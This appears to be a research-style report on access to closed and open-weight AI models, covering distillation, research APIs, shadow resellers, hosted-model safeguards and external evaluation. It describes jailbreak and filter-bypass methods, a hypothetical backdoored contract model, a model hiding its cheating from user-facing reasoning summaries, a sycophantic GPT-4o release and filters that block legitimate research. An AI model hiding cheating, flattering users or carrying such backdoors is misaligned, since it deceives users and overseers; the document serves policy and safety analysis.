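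Regional bans exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so an engineer at such a subsidiary in Singapore can't use it even to work on routine office software.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts forbid customers from training competing models on their models' outputs. A company that summarises contracts might want to save money by training a small model on Claude's summaries, and it would need legal advice on whether that model competes with Claude. The ban also leaves a large gap for data from customers' own products. Barabander and Fox point out in *The API War* that Cursor attracted users with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and then trained a competing model on data from its own product. Shen's experts add that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which would leave model developers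 relying mainly on their contracts.

Providers monitor for patterns across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The contract company also sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, but from one account, which should make it look less suspicious. A firm with many offices and separate accounts could look more like a distiller.

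The three agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This is the worst defence for an honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake, because someone who gets slightly worse summaries, unlike someone who is blocked, may never know there is anything to complain about.

### Restrict access or release faster?

Copying shortens the time in which a developer can charge more than its competitors. Leicht doubts that developers can keep recovering their research costs within about six months, and expects them to respond with stricter identity checks and narrower access. Barabander and Fox, who write for an investment firm, also predict that developers will restrict access, because customers readily switch to whichever model is best, which leaves a developer little protection once others catch up.

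Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month above its serving costs until competitors match it after six months, for a total of $6 billion. If selling only to vetted customers cut its sales by 40%, the model would have to stay ahead for ten months to earn as much. But if the developer replaces it after four months anyway, selling to anyone earns $4 billion and selling only to vetted customers earns $2.4 billion. Restricting sales would then be more profitable only if it also kept competitors further behind the next model.

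Developers replace their models quickly. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, the average time between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases has fallen to 51 days, from 120 in the period before agents and 213 before that. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models only a few months old, so it loses little when somebody copies an older one. But frequent releases don't stop the copying. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copy still takes time to train, and the developer has to keep paying for the research that keeps it ahead.

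For most models, then, a developer does better financially by selling widely, hiding the reasoning and releasing the next model soon. Closing only the API would achieve little, because distillers also use ordinary subscriptions, according to the agencies. To stop them, a developer would also have to restrict its chatbot and coding agent, and give up the revenue from those. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access does seem to prevent copying, but it makes most sense for a model that the developer already has another reason to withhold.

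## What can researchers study through an API, and what can they not?

Outside researchers can use an API to measure how a closed model behaves, but they mostly can't find out why, and they may be unable to repeat the measurement a year later. They need a model's weights to study its internal workings, so they do that work on open-weight models and then have to argue that the results also apply to Claude or GPT.

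### Forms of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted researchers' access to language models into five categories:

- Sampling means sending prompts automatically and collecting the answers. Some researchers also need log-probabilities, the model's scores for possible next tokens, or control over how the software picks a token from those scores.
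- Fine-tuning can follow a standard method or one that the researcher designs.
- Inspecting means reading the weights or the activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt.
- Modifying means changing the weights or activations and seeing what happens to the answer.
- Background information includes the training data, copies of the model saved during training, and related models that differ in one known respect, such as size.

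Basic sampling is black-box access, because the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. Log-probabilities and fine-tuning through an API give grey-box access. White-box access means full freedom to inspect and modify the model. Even a researcher who has all of a model's weights may not know what data its developer trained it on.

Bucknall and Trager also checked what kind of model access 66 AI safety papers from 2020 to early 2023 relied on. Only six used an API alone. Five of those evaluated models' abilities or safety, and one tested how well models handle unusual or hostile inputs. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, relied on an API alone. Almost half of the 66 papers studied a model that the researchers' own organisation had built. The share across the field is probably lower, because the search started from the publications of five AI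 laboratories.

In interviews with 12 researchers, seven, all at universities, said that access partly determined which projects they took on. Eight complained that they lacked basic facts about the models. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned from several credible sources that the model had received no such training.

### What each kind of research needs

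The examples below all concern a model that reads contracts.

| Research | Example | Access needed | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | How often does the model miss a notice period? | Sampling | Yes, for the version tested |
| Comparison of versions | Does the new version miss more than the old one? | Sampling from both, with each kept fixed | Only until the provider retires the old one |
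| Measures of confidence | How close did the model come to giving another date? | Log-probabilities | For some models |
| Fine-tuning studies | Does training on one firm's contracts make other answers worse? | Fine-tuning by a known method | Rarely |
| Interpretability | Which internal activity determines the date? | Reading and changing activations | No |
| Training-data questions | Had the model already seen the test contracts? | The training data, or a way to search it | No |

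An API is enough for some research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accepts closed models for showing that something is possible and for suggesting solutions that people can verify. For example, if GPT-6 Astra writes a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program confirms it, the proof stays valid even if OpenAI later changes the model. An API is also a good way to study a commercial service as its customers use it, including its filters.

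Explaining a result is much harder, for example when social scientists use language models to simulate people. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) point out in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a simulation can reproduce a pattern of human behaviour without producing it the way people do.

Log-probabilities show alternatives that the model's text leaves out. Suppose that when a model writes the month of a notice date, it gives January a 55% probability and February 40%. The answer shows only "January", but a lawyer would want to know about the 40%. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, but Michaelov and colleagues note that a model can't read its own probabilities, so its reply may not match them. Log-probabilities probably help less with models that reason before answering. If a model has already settled on January in its hidden reasoning, it will give January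 a probability near 100% in the answer, even if January is wrong.

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't, so researchers who can't fine-tune a model may underestimate what it can do.

In a typical interpretability experiment, a researcher changes part of the model's internal activity and sees whether the answer changes. For example, a researcher could run a model on two contracts with different end dates, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see which copies change the notice date the model gives. An API that returns only text doesn't allow this. Open weights do, but they don't reveal the training data. To study that, researchers need a model such as OLMo, whose developer also publishes the data.

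### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer in late 2026

OpenAI gives researchers less access to its strongest models than to some weaker ones. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, while a model is reasoning, customers can't get log-probabilities or set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so neither option is available for them. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but then they are testing a form of the models that few people would choose for hard problems.

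OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no fine-tuning for that model, and the company is closing self-service fine-tuning of its older ones. It is less clear whether researchers can use fixed versions of the newer models. In October, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* listed dated versions of GPT-5.5 and many older models, but only undated names for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. An undated name may still refer to one unchanging model, but researchers can't tell from the name alone.

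Claude Fable 5 also reasons before every answer, but Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning. It returns only an optional summary, which may omit the step a researcher is looking for. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5* that it won't retire the model before June 9, 2027, a year after its release.

Someone who runs Kimi K3 on their own server can see its log-probabilities, fine-tune it, read the full text of its reasoning and keep using the same version.

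### Why results are hard to repeat

Once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can't rerun an experiment on it. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects medical research. They searched 61,077 abstracts and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models, in 5,242 papers. More than three-quarters of the mentions were of commercial closed models. In 42% of all mentions, the model had already been retired by the time the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years.

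That figure is already out of date because Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, which had 15% of the mentions, as having no retirement date. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o's remaining dated versions on January 14, 2027. The figure would rise to 56% if every GPT-4o paper appeared less than two years before the shutdown, as most of them probably did. OpenAI gave three months' notice, half of what its policy promises for generally available models. Wolfrath and colleagues used one of those versions, through Microsoft's cloud, to extract the names from the abstracts.

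A finding can still be correct after the model is retired, and readers can check the model's answers if the researchers saved them. But they can't find out whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result. Models can also be retired very soon after they are tested. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that, a month after the measurements, a provider withdrew four of the eight models tested. The researchers also had to retract a finding about which models were accessible, because they couldn't tell from their records whether the model, the provider or their own software had caused the failed requests.

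Models can also change while they remain on sale. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models on the same materials-science task over 18 months and warns that sudden changes in performance can disrupt a long project.

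Researchers may not know which part of a service produced an answer. Chat products usually add hidden instructions to the user's message, and filters may alter or block the reply. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists an option for Claude Fable 5.1 that lets the API retry declined requests on another model. If researchers use it, a test score could combine answers from two models.

Default settings cause similar trouble. GPT-5.6 reuses its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default, while older OpenAI models used only the reasoning from the current turn. Researchers who compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 in long conversations without changing this setting are testing two changes at once. OpenAI publishes that default, but Michaelov and colleagues say providers rarely disclose the hardware or numerical precision they use, which can also affect answers.

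Cost limits how often researchers can repeat a test. Suppose they put 1,000 questions to Claude Fable 5.2 ten times each, and each answer takes 5,000 output tokens, including reasoning. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million, the output costs $2,000. Small differences in a prompt's wording can change the results, so it is sensible to try several wordings, but trying ten would cost $20,000.

### Shadow APIs

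Some researchers can't afford the official service or live where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell it, so they turn to unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". They don't disclose where their answers come from, so a customer who pays for GPT-5 can't be sure of getting it.

Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that used a language-model API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the same web addresses and ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to the official services is restricted.

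In late 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, covering eight models from each of three popular services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds which known model gives the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one, but their answers differed unusually widely from the official service's. In tests on endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged the correct model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time, so random error is unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

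In a second test, the distributions of the official and shadow answers differed significantly in 40 of 66 comparisons.

Six of the eleven endpoints matched a weaker model, but four matched a newer or larger one from the same developer, so the mismatches don't all look like attempts to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. One service sold Gemini 2.0 Flash at about seven times the official price, and its answers matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

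LLMmap is also better at detecting a substitute than at identifying which model it is. It matched the "GPT-5" from two services to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. GLM-4-9B is much too weak to score that well, so the services were probably running a stronger model.

Passing the identity test doesn't guarantee correct results either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. The shadow versions also looked safer than the official one. Under one attack meant to get harmful answers, their average harmfulness score was about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for Google's.

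This doesn't prove that the 187 papers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services, and the services may have changed since the papers' experiments. But the researchers can't be confident that they tested the models they named. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a paper that reports GPT-4's accuracy on medical questions than for one whose method worked with several different models.

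The obvious check is to rerun the experiments through the official API. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would take $50 to $500 per paper in API charges, plus about 40 hours of work. But OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so it is probably too late to rerun experiments that used those models. Four of the 17 resellers have also closed.

A cheaper identity check has worked poorly so far. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) compared the token counts that services reported for the same 30 texts, because related models often split text the same way. The method correctly classified all 12 pairs of models used to develop it. But it could judge only six of 12 new pairs, and recognised just two of the four related pairs among them. A dishonest reseller could also falsify the counts.

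Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who have to use a shadow API to test it beforehand, keep testing it during the study and publish the raw answers. These steps would catch the worst substitutions, but a good imitation of the real model could still pass.

### Which remedies would help?

Researcher access programmes mainly reduce the cost of using the API. OpenAI offered researchers subsidised API use in 2023, according to Bucknall and Trager. Subsidies let a university run more tests, but they don't give it access to activations or keep an old model available. The company also chooses who receives the subsidies, which may make researchers reluctant to criticise it.

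Bucknall and Trager proposed a dedicated research API with log-probabilities, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about training. Researchers would get deeper access as they earned more trust, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra's commercial API offers neither log-probabilities nor fine-tuning. Developers give some official and contracted evaluators special access before a release, but this doesn't help doctoral students.

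Remote access to a model's internals could work technically. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, runs open-weight models on shared servers and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. For closed models, the main obstacle is secrecy. Activations and training details could help a competitor, and a researcher who signs a confidentiality agreement to see them may not be able to publish the evidence for a finding.

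Keeping retired models available to researchers would reveal nothing new and might not cost much. The server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $5,400 a week at the $32 an hour assumed earlier. If OpenAI collected researchers' requests and ran a retired model of that size for one week each quarter, the computing would cost about $21,500 a year. OpenAI already offers some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

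Safety testing through an API can also put a researcher's account at risk. Zhang and colleagues' safety tests combined 150 harmful requests with four methods of attack and ran each combination three times, making 1,800 attempts per model. An automated monitor could easily misclassify these as abuse and close the account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for the researchers, so that a company couldn't simply exclude its critics. This would make such testing less risky, but researchers would still see only what the API returns.

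Publicly funded computing helps researchers who already have a model's weights. In 2024, the US government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource to give researchers computing time and other resources. Such a programme could provide computing for interpretability work on Kimi K3, but it can't provide the weights of Claude.

### When do findings on open-weight models carry over?

Many researchers could use an open-weight model instead of a closed one, or alongside it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) recommends that conferences require at least one open model in each study, so that others can repeat part of the work if a commercial API disappears. Wolfrath and colleagues suggest storing the weights with the paper.

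The best open models are now only months behind the frontier, which weakens the usual objection from 2023 that open models were too weak, although the largest are expensive for a university to run. At that time, one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study how models keep track of variables, such as a letter that stands for a particular word. GPT-4 did this easily, but a large open model struggled, so there was little point in studying how the open model did it.

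A finding from open models is more likely to carry over to closed ones if it appears in several models from different developers and doesn't weaken as the models get larger. Findings that depend on a developer's own safety training or filters are less likely to carry over. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The strings also worked for most requests on GPT-3.5, but for only about 2% on Claude 2. Researchers could not have predicted that difference from the open models alone.

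Researchers can test whether a finding about one model carries over to another by turning it into a prediction about behaviour. Suppose an interpretability study finds that Kimi K3 sometimes takes the last date in a contract as the end date, whatever the contract says. Researchers could send Claude contracts whose last date is not the end date. If Claude makes the same mistake, users of both models need to watch for it, though the cause inside Claude might be different. If Moonshot did train Kimi on Claude's answers, the two models may share behaviours like this without sharing the internal mechanisms that produce them.

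## Can a provider stop misuse better when it hosts the model?

A provider can stop misuse better when it hosts the model, but only until the people it stops can get an equally capable model elsewhere. A company that runs its own model can refuse customers, block dangerous requests, search its records for suspicious patterns and take a faulty version offline. It can't do any of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded. Safeguards on hosted models still miss some misuse and interfere with honest work.

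### What hosting makes possible

| Control | Model hosted by its developer | Open weights on the user's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | The developer can ask for identification and refuse whole countries | Anyone can download the model |
| Filtering requests and answers | The developer's filters run on every request | The user decides whether to run a filter |
| Reviewing patterns across accounts | The developer can compare many requests, if it keeps them | The developer sees no requests |
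| Closing accounts | The developer can cut off a customer within seconds | There is no account to close |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | The change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but the old copies still work |

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests too. But anyone who has the weights can remove most of the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies with such requests. Filters are even easier to remove, because the user can run the model without them. A company such as Fireworks can filter requests to the open models it hosts, but a customer it turns away can find a less careful host or rent a server to run the model.

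### Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions for vetted customers. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, they pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

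At launch, the biology filter sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including those from people doing ordinary research. Anthropic made it this broad because it was no longer sure that its previous approach, blocking only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, was enough.

Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Another tester sent Fable single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, some using one of 30 published jailbreaks. Fable complied with none. These are good results, but a real attacker can keep trying for months.

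Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower way past the filters. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government's response took Fable offline until July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because Anthropic hosts the model, the fix applied to every user at once, but it also made the filters flag harmless programming and debugging more often.

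Many legitimate requests look the same as harmful ones. A company may hire a security tester to break into its network, and the tester takes the same steps as a thief. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, which the text of a request may not show. Fable is meant to block this kind of work for everyone. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error.

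Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless. Sending the harmless requests to a weaker model is better for their users than refusing to answer, but they still don't get the model they chose.

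Providers can reduce the problem by checking requests in stages. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes a filter for Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious for a further check. Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to a weaker model less often than Fable 5 does.

### Keeping customers' data to find patterns

Some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 95%. A filter that checks each request separately treats them as 300 unrelated prompts. Attackers can also divide a job among several accounts or use a login stolen from a respectable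 company.

For this reason, Anthropic began requiring prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days, including when customers bought the models through a cloud company. The requirement also covered business customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

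These rules are fairly strict, but they don't help a customer that must keep its data under its own control. The company that summarises contracts may have promised its clients that nobody else will store their documents. A copy on Anthropic's servers could break that promise even if nobody read it.

Customers objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* calls the policy a big unforced error because OpenAI and others still offered zero retention. Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would see the effect in its revenue and change the policy. On August 19 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's policy. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise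 Frontier Safeguards, when it launched Fable 5.1 soon afterwards.

Both systems let customers keep the records on infrastructure they control while the provider's software searches them for patterns. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the text, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's system instead sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

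Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank, which will want to know if a thief is using its login. It would help much less against a front company set up to misuse Claude, because the warning would go to the people misusing the model. It may also be harder to connect activity spread over several customers when each one holds its own records. Anthropic can limit the risk from front companies by choosing who is eligible. Neither announcement gives a detection rate that would allow a comparison with ordinary storage.

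In November 2026, 30-day storage was still the default for Fable, and Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases. Until it is ready, some customers can use Fable without storage in their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The contract company would need separate terms with Anthropic because it sells its tool to other businesses.

### Closing accounts after the damage

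On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns. One was Russian and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators ran a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

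The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The campaign's social media comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around the block with VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranian operators used VPNs too. A location check won't keep out a professional propaganda group, though it does stop people who don't try very hard.

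The bans also came late. The earliest article OpenAI found under the Iranian campaign's false names dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement. In May 2026 the Russian group released a fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

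Hosting did help OpenAI work out who was behind the Russian institute. The operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing. From these, OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the institute. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would not have had that evidence.

Providers that host their models sometimes catch misuse earlier. In 2025 OpenAI found someone using its models to speed up work on malware called ScopeCreep. It banned the accounts, and other companies took down the repository that held the malware. OpenAI believed it had caught the operation early, according to its report as quoted by CISO2CISO.

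These cases can't show what share of misuse OpenAI stops, because it reports only the misuse it finds.

A ban doesn't stop people from opening new accounts or using another company's model. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it called "Stop News" in October 2024 and was banning its accounts again a year later. By then the operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator using more than one AI model. Each provider sees only the requests made to its own models, and those may look harmless. For example, a script for a video about African politics isn't suspicious until someone connects it to a network of fake accounts.

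Providers can share what they find, and Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and misuse. But the more closely providers compare records with each other, the more they have to reveal about customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

A host can also undo its own mistakes. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which reached all users by the next day. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

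ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had downloaded the model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but many would have kept the old one. Some might have preferred it, since users in a small trial before launch had liked it.

Hosting also meant that the mistake affected more people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good. The faulty version reached everyone within two days. People running their own copies would have switched more slowly, and the first complaints might have warned the rest.

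Shevlane connects a provider's power to withdraw a hosted model with the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is too late to reverse them. But withdrawing a model only helps if the harmful ability isn't available elsewhere.

### What is a delay worth?

The argument that hosting only delays misuse goes as follows:

1. A provider can block or slow some dangerous uses of a model that it hosts.
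2. Some months later, another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous abilities.
3. Users can remove the published model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. From then on, people whom the first provider blocked can do the same things with the published model.
5. The first provider has therefore delayed the misuse without preventing it.

The second step is the least certain, because the usual lag of two to seven months would grow if developers of open-weight models delayed or stopped releasing them. Even a model that matches Claude on general tests may be worse at the task an attacker cares about. But if an equally capable model does appear, the conclusion follows, and the value of hosting depends on what people do in the months before it appears.

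Software repair is the best use of them. A flaw is worth much less to attackers once the software's users have installed a fix. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed it to an attacker just before then would have been very dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

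Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious software flaws, and open-weight models will be able to find the same ones four months later. If defenders can use the new model first and fix 30% of the remaining flaws each month, about 240 will be left when the open-weight models arrive. If they fix only 5% a month, about 815 will be left. The delay therefore helps a company that updates its software automatically much more than it helps a hospital with old machines that are hard to update. Organizations that are slow to install fixes may even be in more danger during the delay, because attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the fix.

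This advantage can last if each new closed model gives defenders another few months, because attackers who rely on open models would always be working with older abilities. But defenders have to keep using that time, or the same attacks will just happen later.

Delay helps less when defences take more than a few months to build. If a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a few months might be enough for laboratories that synthesise DNA to improve their screening of orders, but a new vaccine would probably take longer. Delay still prevents the risk while it lasts, but the risk afterwards is just as high unless someone has built a better defence in the meantime.

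Keeping the newest model from propagandists achieves very little, because older models already write fluent articles and comments, and propagandists can download one. OpenAI said the Russian and Iranian campaigns closely resembled operations from before AI, although AI made some of the work easier. Losing their accounts inconvenienced the operators somewhat, but the publicity probably hurt them more by exposing their false identities.

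### Do open weights help defenders?

Filters can hinder security professionals. Fable's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing and the writing of exploits, both of which are part of their normal work. An open-weight model lets defenders do this work without anyone's approval, keep confidential evidence on their own computers and rely on the model remaining available. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in this way during a security breach. Small software developers may benefit most, because they are less likely than a large bank to qualify for special access to a closed model.

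Security researchers have long believed that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. This supports giving more people tools that find flaws, but it doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. In responsible disclosure, the finder normally tells the software's maker first and allows time for a fix. Someone who uses a downloaded model to find a flaw can keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't been fixed.

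Whether strict filters on a hosted model are worthwhile depends on what other models can already do. If no open model can find a certain kind of flaw, the filters give defenders time. Once several open models can find it, attackers can use those instead, and the filters mainly inconvenience honest customers.

Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which gives the lowest rating to those that add nothing to what attackers can already do. Yet it blocked the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, even though its own tests showed that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same flaws and write the same code. The government was pressing Anthropic to respond, but the new filter probably did little to stop attackers, and it caused more false alarms for programmers.

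## How can outside evaluators check a model they cannot download?

Outside evaluators can check a closed model if its developer gives them more access than it gives customers. The developer can switch off the filters for them, show them the model's full reasoning and even let them examine its internal activity, while keeping the weights on its own servers. By late 2026 a few organisations could test some of the strongest models without filters and see their full reasoning, mostly because the developers had volunteered this access.

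### Why a customer's account isn't enough

A customer who tests a model through its API also tests the filters around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2, like earlier versions, differs from Mythos only in its safeguards. An evaluator who asks Fable to break into a test network may therefore test the filters or a weaker substitute. The result shows what an ordinary customer can do, but not what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a new jailbreak. Approval to use Mythos solves only part of the problem, because Mythos has safeguards too. For the previous versions, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as "more permissive" than Fable's.

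Customers also get a model only after its release, too late for their findings to affect whether it is released. They see at most a summary of its reasoning, which can conceal cheating. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often left its cheating out of the summaries it wrote for users, although it described the tactics as cheating in its hidden reasoning. AISI, the British government's testing institute, discovered this because it could read both the summaries and the hidden reasoning.

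The developer also sets the terms of access, so it can limit how many tests a customer runs in a day or close an account for sending the thousands of harmful requests a safety test may need.

### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. One reason is that nobody can try every input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to find. Someone could train a contract-reading model to leave out penalty clauses whenever a contract mentions a certain company, and an evaluator who never used that company's name would see nothing wrong.

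Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing the parts of a system separately. If a system doesn't explain how to make a poison, auditors can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or is behind a filter that blocked the answer. A developer that knows which tests auditors use can also correct the model's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

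Auditors with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. They can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the probability of a harmful answer, and use them to choose the next prompt to try. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has suppressed, or look for the internal activity behind an answer. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, training data and internal test results, which help them decide where to look.

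*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because the results show how a system behaves in practice, and the same test works on models with very different designs. These are good reasons to keep doing black-box tests, but they don't answer the objection about rare failures. To find out both what a model can do and what its customers can get from it, an evaluator has to test it with and without the filters.

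Access has improved since Casper and colleagues wrote, when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access and a few documents. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still couldn't reliably measure the model's ability, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

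### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator could find out |
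|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version without training to refuse, filters on or off | Main topics in the training data, hidden instructions, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses |
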